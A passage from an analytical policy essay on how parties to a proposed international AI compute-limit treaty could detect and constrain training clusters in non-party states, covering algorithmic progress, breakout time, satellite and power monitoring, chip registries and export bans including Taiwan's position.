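In an emergency, the MIRI draft lets the head of its technical body immediately lower the training ceilings and the registration cutoff for 30 days, after which the Executive Council has to agree for the changes to continue. This can keep the rules up to date for parties to the agreement, but it doesn't constrain states that haven't joined.

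Algorithmic progress may be faster or slower than threefold a year. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) could account for a gain of only about 3,360-fold over a decade, or about 2.25-fold a year, where an earlier study had found 22,000-fold. The next table starts with 390 chips and applies these rates, with tenfold as an intermediate case.

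| Yearly reduction in computation | Chips after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Time until 16 chips suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25-fold | 173 | 77 | 34 | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | 130 | 43 | 14 | 2.9 years |
| 10-fold | 39 | 4 | fewer than 1 | 1.4 years |
| 60-fold | 7 | fewer than 1 | fewer than 1 | 9 months |

The smallest numbers in this table are uncertain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most gains from better algorithms depend on the scale of training. In runs of about 10¹⁶ FLOP, algorithms may have improved only 20-fold in ten years, less than hardware did. But 14 chips perform more than a million times that much computation in a month, so this result calls for caution about extrapolating to small clusters without refuting the numbers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measured progress more directly, by looking for later models that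 matched earlier frontier models with less training computation, but it had too few cases at different scales to test whether the rate of progress depends on scale.

Progress is also uneven. On a logarithmic scale, 72 percent of the gains measured in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* came from one change, the switch from an older network design to the transformer, on which today's large language models are based. Scher and colleagues cite a smaller effect for the transformer, a 7.2-fold reduction in the compute required, but that still equals nearly two years of average progress. A registration cutoff might hold for years and then become obsolete within months of one discovery. If a laboratory in a state outside the agreement made the discovery, the parties might not hear of it.

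### Starting from a downloaded model

A holdout could start with a published model instead of training its first one from scratch. Developers have published the parameters of many large models, including DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4×10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, trained with about 5×10²⁴. Training gpt-oss-120B would occupy 390 H100s for five months, but anyone can download the finished model. According to Barnett, the parameters of the top open models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. He adds that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run.

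The holdout could then train the downloaded model further. The MIRI draft limits parties to 10²³ FLOP of such training, which 390 chips can perform in three days and 16 chips in about ten weeks. How much this would improve the model's abilities depends on the training method. Scher and colleagues are particularly concerned about methods that get much more out of further training, or out of letting a finished model compute longer on each problem, because such methods could arrive with little warning.

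How much compute a holdout would need depends heavily on which models developers have published by the time an agreement starts. If no published model is dangerous in itself, the holdout still has to do more training, which parties have some chance of noticing. But if a published model could cause a catastrophe, or do AI research well enough to help build a model that could, a limit on training comes too late. Parties would then have to supervise every cluster able to run the model, which Barnett thinks may be prohibitively difficult. A holdout could also run a model capable of AI research on its chips to develop better algorithms, which would make the numbers in the table above fall faster.

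### Finding and stopping a run in time

A ceiling can survive the existence of capable outsiders if parties can find a prohibited run and stop it before it ends. The condition is:

detection time + response time < breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state needs to complete a prohibited run once it decides to. For a state that already has its cluster, this is T in the formula. Other states have to stop the run before it ends, because destroying the cluster afterwards does not destroy the model. Its owner can copy the parameters anywhere, and Barnett argues that even if every copy were deleted, it could be infeasible to prove this to other states.

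The formula also gives the largest outside cluster that parties could safely leave alone. If they need three months to discover a training run and another three to stop it, a cluster must have fewer than 65 chips under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, fewer than 650 under 10²⁵, and fewer than 65,000 under 10²⁷.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that facilities with 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody hides them, and that detection becomes much harder below that size. A cluster of 10,000 would complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours and one of 10²⁵ in 12 days, but would need more than three years for 10²⁷. A high limit is therefore much easier to defend against outsiders than a low one. However, it also lets everyone, inside and outside the agreement, train more capable models, and its advantage doesn't last. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year,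 the same 10,000 chips could after three years match what a 10²⁷ run originally achieved in about six weeks of training.

Response time is harder to estimate, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not analyze what happens after detection. If a holdout had 150,000 networked chips and a target of 10²⁶ FLOP, the sanctions that the MIRI draft puts before protective actions would have eight days to work. For a state that already has a large cluster, the condition fails unless parties are prepared to act almost immediately or before any run begins.

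Agreements can lengthen breakout time. Aguirre's proposal also caps a cluster's speed at 10²⁰ operations per second, so a single cluster would need 116 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP. The proposal by Miotti and co-authors sets the cap at 10¹⁹, which would raise that to about three years. Scher and colleagues considered destroying existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they think inspectors can verify what chips are doing, which would let the world keep using them safely.

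That reasoning holds only in states that admit inspectors. States outside the agreement accept neither inspectors nor speed caps, so the only way to lengthen their breakout time is to keep them from getting the chips.

### Slowing a race or preventing a single system

Whether a few hundred or a few hundred thousand outside chips are too many depends on what the limit is for.

Governments might only want to slow a race between the leading developers, so that neither side feels forced to take risks to keep up. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for numerical caps, had a similarly modest aim. It hindered the development of larger warheads by limiting American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, and a test by a third country did not defeat that purpose.

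Under such a limit, states that are far behind do little harm. Scher and Thiergart describe a "performance effect", in which those with the most compute tend to have the most capable models as long as better algorithms are available to everyone. If a policy targets only the highest abilities at a given time, watching the largest players may be enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the computation used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. A state whose cluster stays the same size falls behind by that factor every year.

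This protection weakens once the leaders accept a ceiling, because their lead stops growing. Suppose that parties stop at 10²⁷ FLOP and a holdout has 10,000 chips. In 90 days the holdout can perform about 7.7×10²⁵ operations, or one-thirteenth of the ceiling. If it doubles its chips every year, in less than four years it will be able to reach the ceiling in a 90-day run. A limit meant to slow a race therefore also needs a policy towards outsiders, though not immediately.

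A limit meant to prevent any single dangerous system has no margin for unregistered compute. Scher and colleagues believe that one superintelligence built anywhere could end human life. If so, a developer who builds one five years late is as dangerous as one who builds it first. This premise cannot be tested with the compute figures, yet the acceptable number of outside chips depends on it, ranging from hardly any for someone who believes it to quite a large number for someone who doesn't.

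Barnett argues that slowing AI development takes largely the same monitoring as halting it, because a state that slows down needs assurance that its rivals are doing so too. This is convincing for the rivals' own data centres, although slowing may require less control over outsiders than halting does. A state with 390 chips could exceed the MIRI ceiling in a month, but it could not change the course of a race between the United States and China.

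### Could the United States and China contain everyone else?

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US and China agreed to a halt without enforcement, another developer would overtake them in a couple of years. They cite comparisons of countries' models by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI systems. They say it is unclear how long it would take to get from the current frontier to superintelligence.

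A lack of chips would not prevent another developer from overtaking. All other states together had about 3.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1 percent of those could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. American companies own some of these chips and could block large runs on them, but only if Washington required it, which would already be a form of enforcement.

A better reason to doubt the estimate is that developers who are behind learn from the leaders' published methods and models, and a halt that included research restrictions would cut off much of that supply. Within a couple of years, they might well reach the point where the leaders stopped, but going further would require their own discoveries, which could take considerably longer. The estimate is therefore more plausible for catching up with the leaders than for overtaking them.

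Scher and colleagues are more optimistic about a halt with enforcement. They believe a coalition led by the United States and China, if it were very concerned about superintelligence, could either bring other developers into the agreement or suppress their work enough to remove the threat. Koopmanschap and Barten support part of this. They expect that parties could now keep new chips from outsiders. They reason that so few firms make advanced chips and the equipment for them that parties could, in the worst case, stop production altogether. But they assess only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial or sovereignty problems. Stopping production also would not affect the chips that outsiders already have.

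Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, was more cautious in 2026. He thinks that diplomatic or economic pressure or the threat of force might be enough to manage a few uncooperative states, but that enough untracked hardware in those states could make the whole tracking system infeasible. Governments that expect a ban might stockpile chips before it takes effect, and researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Both problems would grow during the negotiations, when every government could see a ban coming.

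The optimistic claim also depends heavily on the words "very concerned". If the United States and China both feared superintelligence more than each other, they would together have most of the world's compute and great influence over the rest. But in November 2026 they were still disputing whether China may buy advanced chips at all.

Mueller raises a more fundamental objection, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the strongest sceptical position in the literature. He argues that AI compute is just distributed computing, and that governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic. He was not responding to the MIRI draft, and his objection overstates the control the draft would need. The draft covers clusters of specialised chips from a handful of manufacturers and exempts anything below 16 H100-equivalents.

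But his objection becomes stronger as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a single chip could do the work of the 390 chips that could break the MIRI ceiling in a month after about five and a half years. If they become ten times as efficient each year, that would take about two and a half years. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that continued progress would eventually make ordinary consumer computers dangerous. They are not sure that anyone could monitor such computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

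## Finding clusters in states that accept no inspection

Parties to an agreement have to judge a state's clusters from outside if it refuses inspectors. They can photograph sites from orbit, look for heavy electricity use, trace chip sales, recruit informants and read what companies and officials publish. How much they learn depends mostly on the cluster's size and how hard its owner tries to hide it.

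Scher and colleagues estimate that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find those with around 10,000. They say it is unclear whether those with 1,000 can be found, and think the search may start to become quite difficult below 100. These estimates are judgements rather than test results, and they concern parties collecting chips on their own territory, where police can question suppliers and inspectors can enter a suspicious building. They are probably too optimistic for a state that refuses inspection.

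The same draft rates particular methods of checking on another country, and the table gives its ratings for those that can work without the host government's help.

| Method | 100,000 chips | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite and aerial images | very useful | very useful | somewhat | – | – |
| Electricity use | very useful | very useful | – | – | – |
| Chip sales records | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
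| Black-market monitoring | – | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |
| Intelligence sources and interviews | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat | somewhat |
| Whistleblowers | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful | very useful |

Below about 10,000 chips, parties would depend mainly on information from records and people. The ratings also assume that inspectors can visit a suspected site to confirm what is there, which they could not do in a state that accepts no inspection.

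### Satellite images

A large AI data centre produces so much heat that its cooling equipment usually stands outside, on the roof or along the walls. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts look for this equipment together with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Warehouses and factories rarely have all three. The signs vary by country. In China, for example, the substation is often inside a building with only the cables showing.

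Analysts can also estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment:

power of the computing equipment = (cooling capacity per unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

Analysts at Epoch AI estimate the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its floor area and the number and width of its fans. They include an overhead for heat from other equipment, such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document. But the method gives badly wrong results if analysts misidentify the equipment. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

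Finding an unknown site is harder than measuring a known one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts and concludes that ordinary satellite photographs are poorly suited to finding unknown data centres. One of its cases is a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. A photograph from May 2024, five months before the developer Khazna announced the project, shows little more than two fenced construction yards and some storage units, which would have given an observer little reason to connect the site with AI.

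The photographs were much more useful once analysts knew the site. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete, but a photograph from earlier that month shows the builders had not finished the foundations. The steel was only nearing completion in August.

Epoch AI usually learns of a site from news reports, company announcements or social media before it looks at satellite images. It estimates that its public database covers 45 percent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 78 percent. Epoch AI concentrates on large, recent data centres, so the missing share does not measure how many sites analysts would miss if they searched everywhere. But most owners of the missing chips are probably not trying to hide them, and chips that a government was trying to hide would be harder to find.

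Such a government could copy existing designs. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space. Smaller clusters can go into existing buildings, so there is no construction to notice.

Spotting data centres during construction gives parties their best early warning. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If parties notice a large new site during construction, they may have a year or more to respond before anyone can train a model there.

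### Electricity and heat

An H100 draws 700 watts, so a cluster of 100,000 needs 70 megawatts for the chips alone. It usually also needs large transmission lines, which can be seen even in public satellite images. Scher and colleagues say that burying the lines would take a long time and that the digging would show up in satellite images. They are more concerned that a cluster could be disguised as an aluminium smelter or a desalination plant, since these facilities use similar amounts of power. They propose inspecting every smelter, but parties to an agreement could not do that in a state that refused entry.

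The electricity use of small clusters is hard to distinguish from ordinary demand. Sixteen H100s draw about 11 kilowatts, and 1,000 draw 700 kilowatts, before cooling and other equipment. Training the language model BLOOM, released in 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, or about as much as 200 homes use.

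Infrared sensors can pick up the heat from an undeclared data centre, but neither heat nor electricity use reveals what the computers are doing. A climate simulation can look much like AI training. No published study has measured how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. That rate matters a great deal if an alarm could lead to sanctions or an attack.

### Huawei's data centre in Horinger

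Epoch AI's November 2026 study *Huawei Horinger* estimates, without an on-site inspection, that Huawei's Horinger data centre holds 81,000 H100-equivalents and supplies 170 megawatts to its computing equipment. The estimate combines seven high-resolution satellite images with the cooling calculation, company disclosures and assumptions about which chips Huawei had available.

Analysts tracked each building at the site. They assumed a building was working when its structure was complete and satellite images showed the coloured smears that turning cooling fans leave.

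| Date in 2025–26 | Observation | Estimated H100-equivalents in use |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | Fans turning at Building 1 | 19,000 |
| 5 March 2026 | Water vapour above Building 1, none above Building 4, where a crane still stood | 19,000 |
| 12 May 2026 | Fans turning and cars parked at Building 4 | 41,000 |
| 18 August 2026 | Fans turning at Building 5 | 81,000 |

To estimate computing capacity from power, Epoch AI assumes that the site uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips and that about 76 percent of the racks are occupied, a figure reported for the wider Horinger development zone. If every rack were full, the same calculation would give about 107,000 H100-equivalents.

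The entry for Horinger gives no margin of error, but Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its data centre power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger, that factor gives a range of 121 to 238 megawatts, or about 58,000 to 113,000 H100-equivalents if the assumptions about chips and racks are right.

Whether this uncertainty matters depends on the training ceiling. Under the earlier assumptions for H100s, a cluster anywhere in that range could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in two and a half to five hours, so a better estimate would make little difference. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take three and a half to nearly seven months, and that difference could decide whether parties had time to respond.

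Huawei's weaker chips also make the Horinger site easier to see, because they need more power for the same computing capacity. The site needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.85 for SpaceX's Colossus 2, based on the 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. A 50-megawatt site, at the lower end of the range the Federation of American Scientists studied, could hold about 24,000 H100-equivalents at Horinger's efficiency or 59,000 at that of Colossus 2. Both are well above the 10,000 that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find. Those services have better satellites and other sources, but public work does not show that they could find a site with only 10,000 H100-equivalents.

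The MIRI draft restricts research on designing more efficient chips, partly because such chips make data centres easier to conceal. These restrictions bind only parties to the agreement.

Horinger was public from the start. Work began in October 2023 with an official ceremony, and a local government announcement about Building 2 helped Epoch AI predict that the building would open in December 2026. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders can measure a large, known data centre, but weak evidence that they could find a hidden one.

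The images also left a gap of nearly nine months, between June 2025 and March 2026. Building 1 alone could have completed a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about two months of that time. A government could photograph the site far more often, but it would still see only the fans, not the computation.

### Chip sales, customs records and subtraction

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Such sites may be hard to detect, especially if a developer splits a training run among many small ones, but only a few manufacturers make the chips.

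A registry of parties' clusters makes this kind of tracking much more informative, because parties can subtract what they know from what factories have made:

missing chips = chips made − chips destroyed − chips declared by parties

The MIRI draft counts broken chips as working until someone certifies their destruction. Otherwise, an owner could report chips as scrapped and send them abroad. To find clusters, Scher and colleagues would start with several years of sales records from chip designers and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. They expect that even among secret government programmes, most bought their chips through channels that investigators can trace at some point.

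Subtraction works only if the totals are very accurate. Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents and non-parties hold 700,000, as in the largest agreement considered earlier. An error of 1 percent in the world total is 200,000 H100-equivalents, more than a quarter of the non-parties' holdings. A cluster of that size could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in under an hour and a half. Even an error of 0.1 percent could conceal 20,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete the same run in 14 hours.

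Current public estimates are far less accurate than this. Epoch AI's sales figures for particular chips could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5. To do better, parties would need factory records and serial numbers. Some of these records may be missing for older chips, and a sales record may list a reseller instead of the final owner. Chips that a non-party makes for itself would not appear in the parties' records.

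The result also gives only the number of missing chips, not their location. A missing chip might be in a non-party's cluster, in a warehouse, or in an undeclared cluster inside a party state. Serial numbers would help, since investigators who found a chip in a repair shop or on the black market could check whether it was on the list of missing chips.

Customs records can narrow the search to a country. Epoch AI reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. It considers the gap consistent with smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips. But this comparison requires honest figures from at least one side, and a non-party that wanted to hide its imports could stop publishing them. Its trading partners' export records would remain, but smugglers can mislabel goods or send them through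 a third country.

The registry can help locate clusters in a more modest way. If analysts see an unexplained electrical load in a party's territory, inspectors can visit the site and rule it out. Intelligence agencies can then devote more satellite time and staff to states that inspectors cannot visit.

### Informants and public sources

People can reveal clusters that satellites would miss. Building and running a data centre involves researchers, equipment vendors, cooling technicians and many others, any of whom might disclose it. Scher and colleagues expect whistleblowers to be more common if their agreement is adopted, because concern about AI would already be widespread.

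The rating of whistleblowers as very useful even for clusters of 16 chips is hard to accept. A project with 100,000 chips needs many workers, while a handful of trusted people could run 16 chips in one room. Whistleblowers may also come forward only after a training run has ended. The worry about AI that led parties to sign may be much weaker in a state that chose to stay out.

To make it safer to come forward, the draft provides asylum, travel documents and safe transit for people who report dangerous AI activities, and for their families. This protection covers reports of any activity that poses a serious risk of human extinction, not only violations of the agreement, so an engineer from a non-party could qualify. The United States has made similar offers before. A 1949 law allowed up to 100 defectors a year to settle there with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to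 scientists from the former Soviet Union. However, parties can protect informants from a non-party only once they have left, because the non-party has not agreed to the ban on retaliation.

Public sources are cheaper, and at Horinger they supplied details that photographs could not. They are least reliable when a government controls what companies and officials publish. The Ajman announcements show that companies can exaggerate their progress even without censorship.

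### Article X of the MIRI draft

Under Article X of the draft by Scher and colleagues, parties are to monitor one another with national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, signals interception and other remote sensing. Parties also promise not to interfere with this monitoring or conceal evidence from it. Non-parties make no such promise, so they are free to hide their cooling towers under a roof.

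The article is much weaker on non-parties. Parties are "encouraged, but not obligated" to cooperate in detecting dangerous AI activities in those states and to support one another's monitoring. The drafters' reasons are that every state able to watch for superintelligence already has a strong motive to do so, and that it would be unprecedented to give the agreement's technical body an intelligence service that could do the job alone. The motive is plausible if governments share the drafters' fears. But a party might still withhold what it knows about an ally, and nothing in Article X would require it to share.

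The Executive Council may ask a non-party for information, but the non-party has no duty to answer. The United States and China must both agree to the request, though either could investigate on its own. The technical body must give both countries everything it receives. Other parties may receive sensitive information if the council invites them to its deliberations.

The article also provides for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Once the council approves one, "the nation in which the site is present" must grant access within 24 hours. The draft cannot bind a non-party, and despite the word "nation", the rest of the procedure fits only parties. Inspectors need the approval of "the Party being inspected", and the limit of 20 inspections a year applies to a party's territory. The procedure is modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives each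 member the right to request inspections of other members.

The nuclear precedents in the draft's commentary have the same limitation. Intelligence from member states helped the International Atomic Energy Agency investigate undeclared enrichment in Iran and led it to demand a special inspection in North Korea. Both countries were parties to the NPT at the time, so the agency had a legal basis for asking to see more. Parties to an AI agreement might have equally good intelligence about a non-party but no right to check it on the ground.

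### What other verification methods need from the host

Most proposed methods for checking how chips are used depend on the host's cooperation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reviews 20 mechanisms and finds that those most needed to verify a treaty are also the least mature. One of the more developed mechanisms is software that recognises AI training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. It has reached 95 percent accuracy, but with data from cooperative cloud companies. Nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work, and a state outside the agreement could withhold the data.

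Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is likely feasible for many agreements, but only with some participation from the monitored countries. Two of their methods require access to the site. In the first, a data centre records all its work and lets inspectors rerun samples of it, to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. They looked to forthcoming work by Baker and colleagues for progress on this accounting. The second method limits the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can run finished models but cannot efficiently train large ones together.

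Having chips report their own location would require less access. A chip's response times to servers around the world could show roughly where it is. But existing chips would need an update, which a holdout could refuse to install. Scher and colleagues also doubt that the security of current chips would withstand a determined state. New chips could have the feature built in, but a holdout that obtained some could keep them off the internet.

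Without the host's consent, parties can therefore often establish that a large cluster exists and estimate its capacity, but they can rarely show what it is doing. A site like Horinger could be training a model above the ceiling or answering questions from millions of chatbot users, and its fans would run in either case. Unless an informant or intercepted message revealed the site's actual use, parties would have to decide how to treat it based on what it could do.

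## Bans on selling chips and chip-making equipment to non-parties

Parties can rarely tell what a non-party's chips are doing, so they have a strong reason to keep non-parties from getting chips. Article VI of the MIRI draft is meant to do this by tracking AI chips from the factory to the data centre and denying non-parties both the chips and the machines that make them.

### Article VI of the MIRI draft

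The controls begin with production, where the agreement's technical body coordinates monitoring of every factory that makes or might be making AI chips. The body tracks each new chip through fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly until it is in a declared cluster. It also monitors production of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged next to the processor in an AI chip. A factory that the body cannot monitor must stop making AI chips until monitoring is possible.

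Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. For thirteen years, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories and weigh, or sometimes X-ray, any vehicle big enough to carry a missile. A chip is much easier to carry out of a factory, and its function is hard to judge from the outside. But inspectors inside the factory can easily tell AI chips from phone chips by their large memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

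The rules on transfers depend on the goods and the buyer.

| Goods | Transfers within or between parties | Transfers to non-parties |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Machines for making AI chips | Consensus of the Executive Council | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips and the machines for making them | No restriction | Authorisation and tracking |

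Under a presumption of denial, the technical body refuses a sale unless it makes an exception. The rule also covers companies and other organisations outside party states, so a non-party could not avoid it by buying through a private firm on its territory.

The last row of the table covers more than AI hardware, because the draft defines advanced chips as those made with 28-nanometre technology or finer, which includes the processors in phones, laptops and many cars. The draft gives no criteria for authorising these sales and does not specify whether selling a finished phone counts as transferring the chips inside it. If the technical body routinely approved such sales, the rule would barely affect non-parties. If it refused them, the agreement would deprive whole populations of ordinary electronics, and far fewer governments would be willing to enforce it.

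The Executive Council may also cap the world's yearly production of AI chips. The cap is meant to let parties replace ageing chips and expand modestly, while preventing any of them from stockpiling chips before leaving the agreement.

### Why machines face stricter rules than chips

Scher and colleagues treat chip-making machines more strictly than chips because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can keep producing new ones for many more. They are especially worried about a state that joins the agreement, builds a chip industry with imported machines and then withdraws.

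Suppose a state leaves an agreement with 100,000 AI chips that each last five years. If it can't get more, it has none left after five years. If it also has a factory that makes 50,000 chips a year, its stock eventually settles at 250,000. The factory would need spare parts and materials from abroad, which parties would stop supplying, so its output would probably fall. But the state would still have much longer to complete a prohibited training run than it would without the factory.

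This precaution requires the United States and China to both approve every sale of a chip-making machine, even between two companies in the same country. Intel would need China's consent to buy a Dutch machine for a factory in Arizona, and a Chinese manufacturer would need US consent to buy a machine from a Chinese supplier. The council is supposed to consider only whether the recipient might divert the machine or withdraw from the agreement, but neither country has to justify a veto, so each could use its veto to hold back the other's industry.

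### The equivalent clauses in two other proposals

Miotti's treaty has no rule on selling chips or chip-making equipment, though its preamble supports efforts to safeguard the trade in powerful AI hardware. The treaty prohibits the transfer of AI systems above its ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a party could not give a non-party a forbidden model, but could sell it the chips needed to train one. The treaty would take effect 60 days after the second state ratified it, when almost every country would still be a non-party and free to buy chips.

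The Secure Chips Agreement would make chip sales depend on certification. The restriction would apply only to large quantities of the most advanced AI chips, and parties could reassess a state that later complied with the international agency's safeguards (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, even a non-party that behaved perfectly would face a presumption of denial.

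Belfield's proposal also restricts far fewer goods. He estimates that the chips it covers make up less than 1 percent of chips made with processes finer than 7 nanometres, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Parties would first assign these chips unique identifiers and record them in a common register, then audit the chain of custody and build security features into new chips. They would withhold chips from states that did not take part only after these steps. He thinks reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough for the first stage.

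He expects the ban to work quickly because advanced chips are hard to stockpile. Better ones come out so often that a company with last year's chips falls behind. This is a good argument if the aim is to keep outsiders from competing with the leading developers, but a much weaker one for enforcing a fixed ceiling, which outsiders could still exceed with old chips.

Belfield's ban would probably apply to China, because he thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that includes China. But in the MIRI draft, China helps enforce the ban.

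### Chokepoints in the supply chain

A sales ban works only if the buyer cannot get the goods elsewhere. AI chips are unusually vulnerable to such a ban because several steps in making them depend on very few companies. A manufacturer prints the circuits onto silicon with a lithography machine, which must use extreme-ultraviolet light for the most advanced chips. Another company usually supplies the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a packaging plant joins it to the processor.

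| Step | Main suppliers | Concentration in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | One supplier |
| Advanced logic chips | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea), Intel (United States) | TSMC had around 90 percent |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | Two or three companies dominated |

Scher and colleagues add that most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, which probably only two or three plants can run. Packaging remains concentrated in Taiwan. Design is a weaker chokepoint because Google and Amazon design their own chips, though Nvidia is the largest designer. A stolen design can also cross a border as a computer file, but making the chip still requires a factory.

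Belfield compares the AI supply chain with nuclear trade. Each dual-use good that the main nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have between one and three. On this measure, a ban on chip sales should be easier to enforce than existing nuclear controls.

A ban on selling finished chips to a non-party works only if every state with a significant seller takes part, because one willing seller is enough to break it. Parties can stop a non-party from building its own advanced factory by controlling just one step that it cannot do without, so the Netherlands alone could do more against new factories than against sales of finished chips.

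Researchers disagree about how long this leverage will last. Belfield thinks the concentration is unlikely to change in the foreseeable future, since it took decades and trillions of dollars to build and the companies have kept high profit margins despite attempts to compete with them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the opportunity is already narrowing and that export controls will lose their effectiveness if fabrication spreads to more countries. The main uncertainty is China, which already makes AI chips. Smuggling is another way around the ban, regardless of who controls the factories.

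### The states whose membership a ban needs

Belfield names five supplier states: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. Japan is on the list mainly for its silicon wafers, chemicals and manufacturing machines. Germany could be added because the optics company Zeiss has its factories there that make the mirrors for ASML's most advanced machines. If China joined, as the MIRI draft assumes, the agreement would also cover its factories. If it didn't, parties would have to treat it as both the largest buyer they were refusing and a possible seller to everyone else.

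The supplier states already cooperate with American export controls. Belfield attributes this to shared concern about China's abilities and to their alliances with the United States. Neither motive applies easily to an agreement that China helps to run. South Korea might still join because it feared dangerous AI or needed other parties' goods, but it could no longer see the controls as a way to keep China behind.

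Under the MIRI draft, the Netherlands' most valuable technology company could not sell a machine without American and Chinese approval, and the Dutch government would have no vote on the council. Scher and colleagues expect that states with "specific leverage over AI development" may be added to the council, and the Netherlands would be an obvious candidate. But each new member would also have a veto, which would make machine sales and exceptions for non-parties harder to approve.

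A supplier that stayed out of the agreement could do harm for years. If South Korea refused to join, parties would stop selling it lithography machines, but its existing machines would work until they needed parts that Korean companies could not make. Parties would lose access to much of the world's HBM unless South Korea kept selling it to them. The draft would allow these sales because it restricts what parties sell to non-parties, not what they buy from them. South Korea could use this trade to bargain for an exception.

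### Taiwan

Taiwan, the main chip supplier, is the hardest case because it cannot easily join as a state. China regards it as part of its own territory and would be unlikely to sign an agreement that treated it as a separate country. Most other governments do not recognise it as one either. If Taiwan stayed outside the agreement, Article VI of the draft, read literally, would require a presumption of denial for machines sold to TSMC, cutting off the chipmaker on which the parties themselves depend.

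Scher and colleagues take Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections as their model. The government in Taipei ratified the NPT in 1970, when it still held China's seat at the United Nations, which it lost in 1971. That December, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), Taiwan and the United States concluded the agreement under which inspectors still work on the island. The IAEA describes its relations with Taiwan as non-governmental, which has allowed inspections to continue for over fifty years without settling Taiwan's status.

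Formal inspections alone did not stop Taiwan from working secretly towards nuclear weapons. The work continued until 1988, when Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear official and CIA informant, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan shut down a research reactor. It had the leverage to do so because Taiwan relied on the United States for nuclear fuel and military protection.

With chips, some of this dependence is reversed, because Taiwan is the supplier. Many Taiwanese think that the world's need for TSMC helps protect them from a Chinese attack. Taiwan would have good reason to refuse an arrangement on the nuclear model, which would open its most valuable factories to a technical body that China co-supervises and that must share what it learns with Beijing. If the arrangement treated Taiwan as a party for machine sales, China could also veto every expansion of TSMC's production.

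A workable arrangement would probably require changes to the draft. The council could approve machines for TSMC under a standing exception, and inspectors from countries other than China could report only how many AI chips left each plant and where they went. Another legal model is the World Trade Organization, which Taiwan joined in 2002 as a separate customs territory, a status that suits export rules and does not require statehood. But customs status would not address Taiwan's security concerns, and China would have to agree to any limits on its access.

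### Nuclear exports and the exception for India

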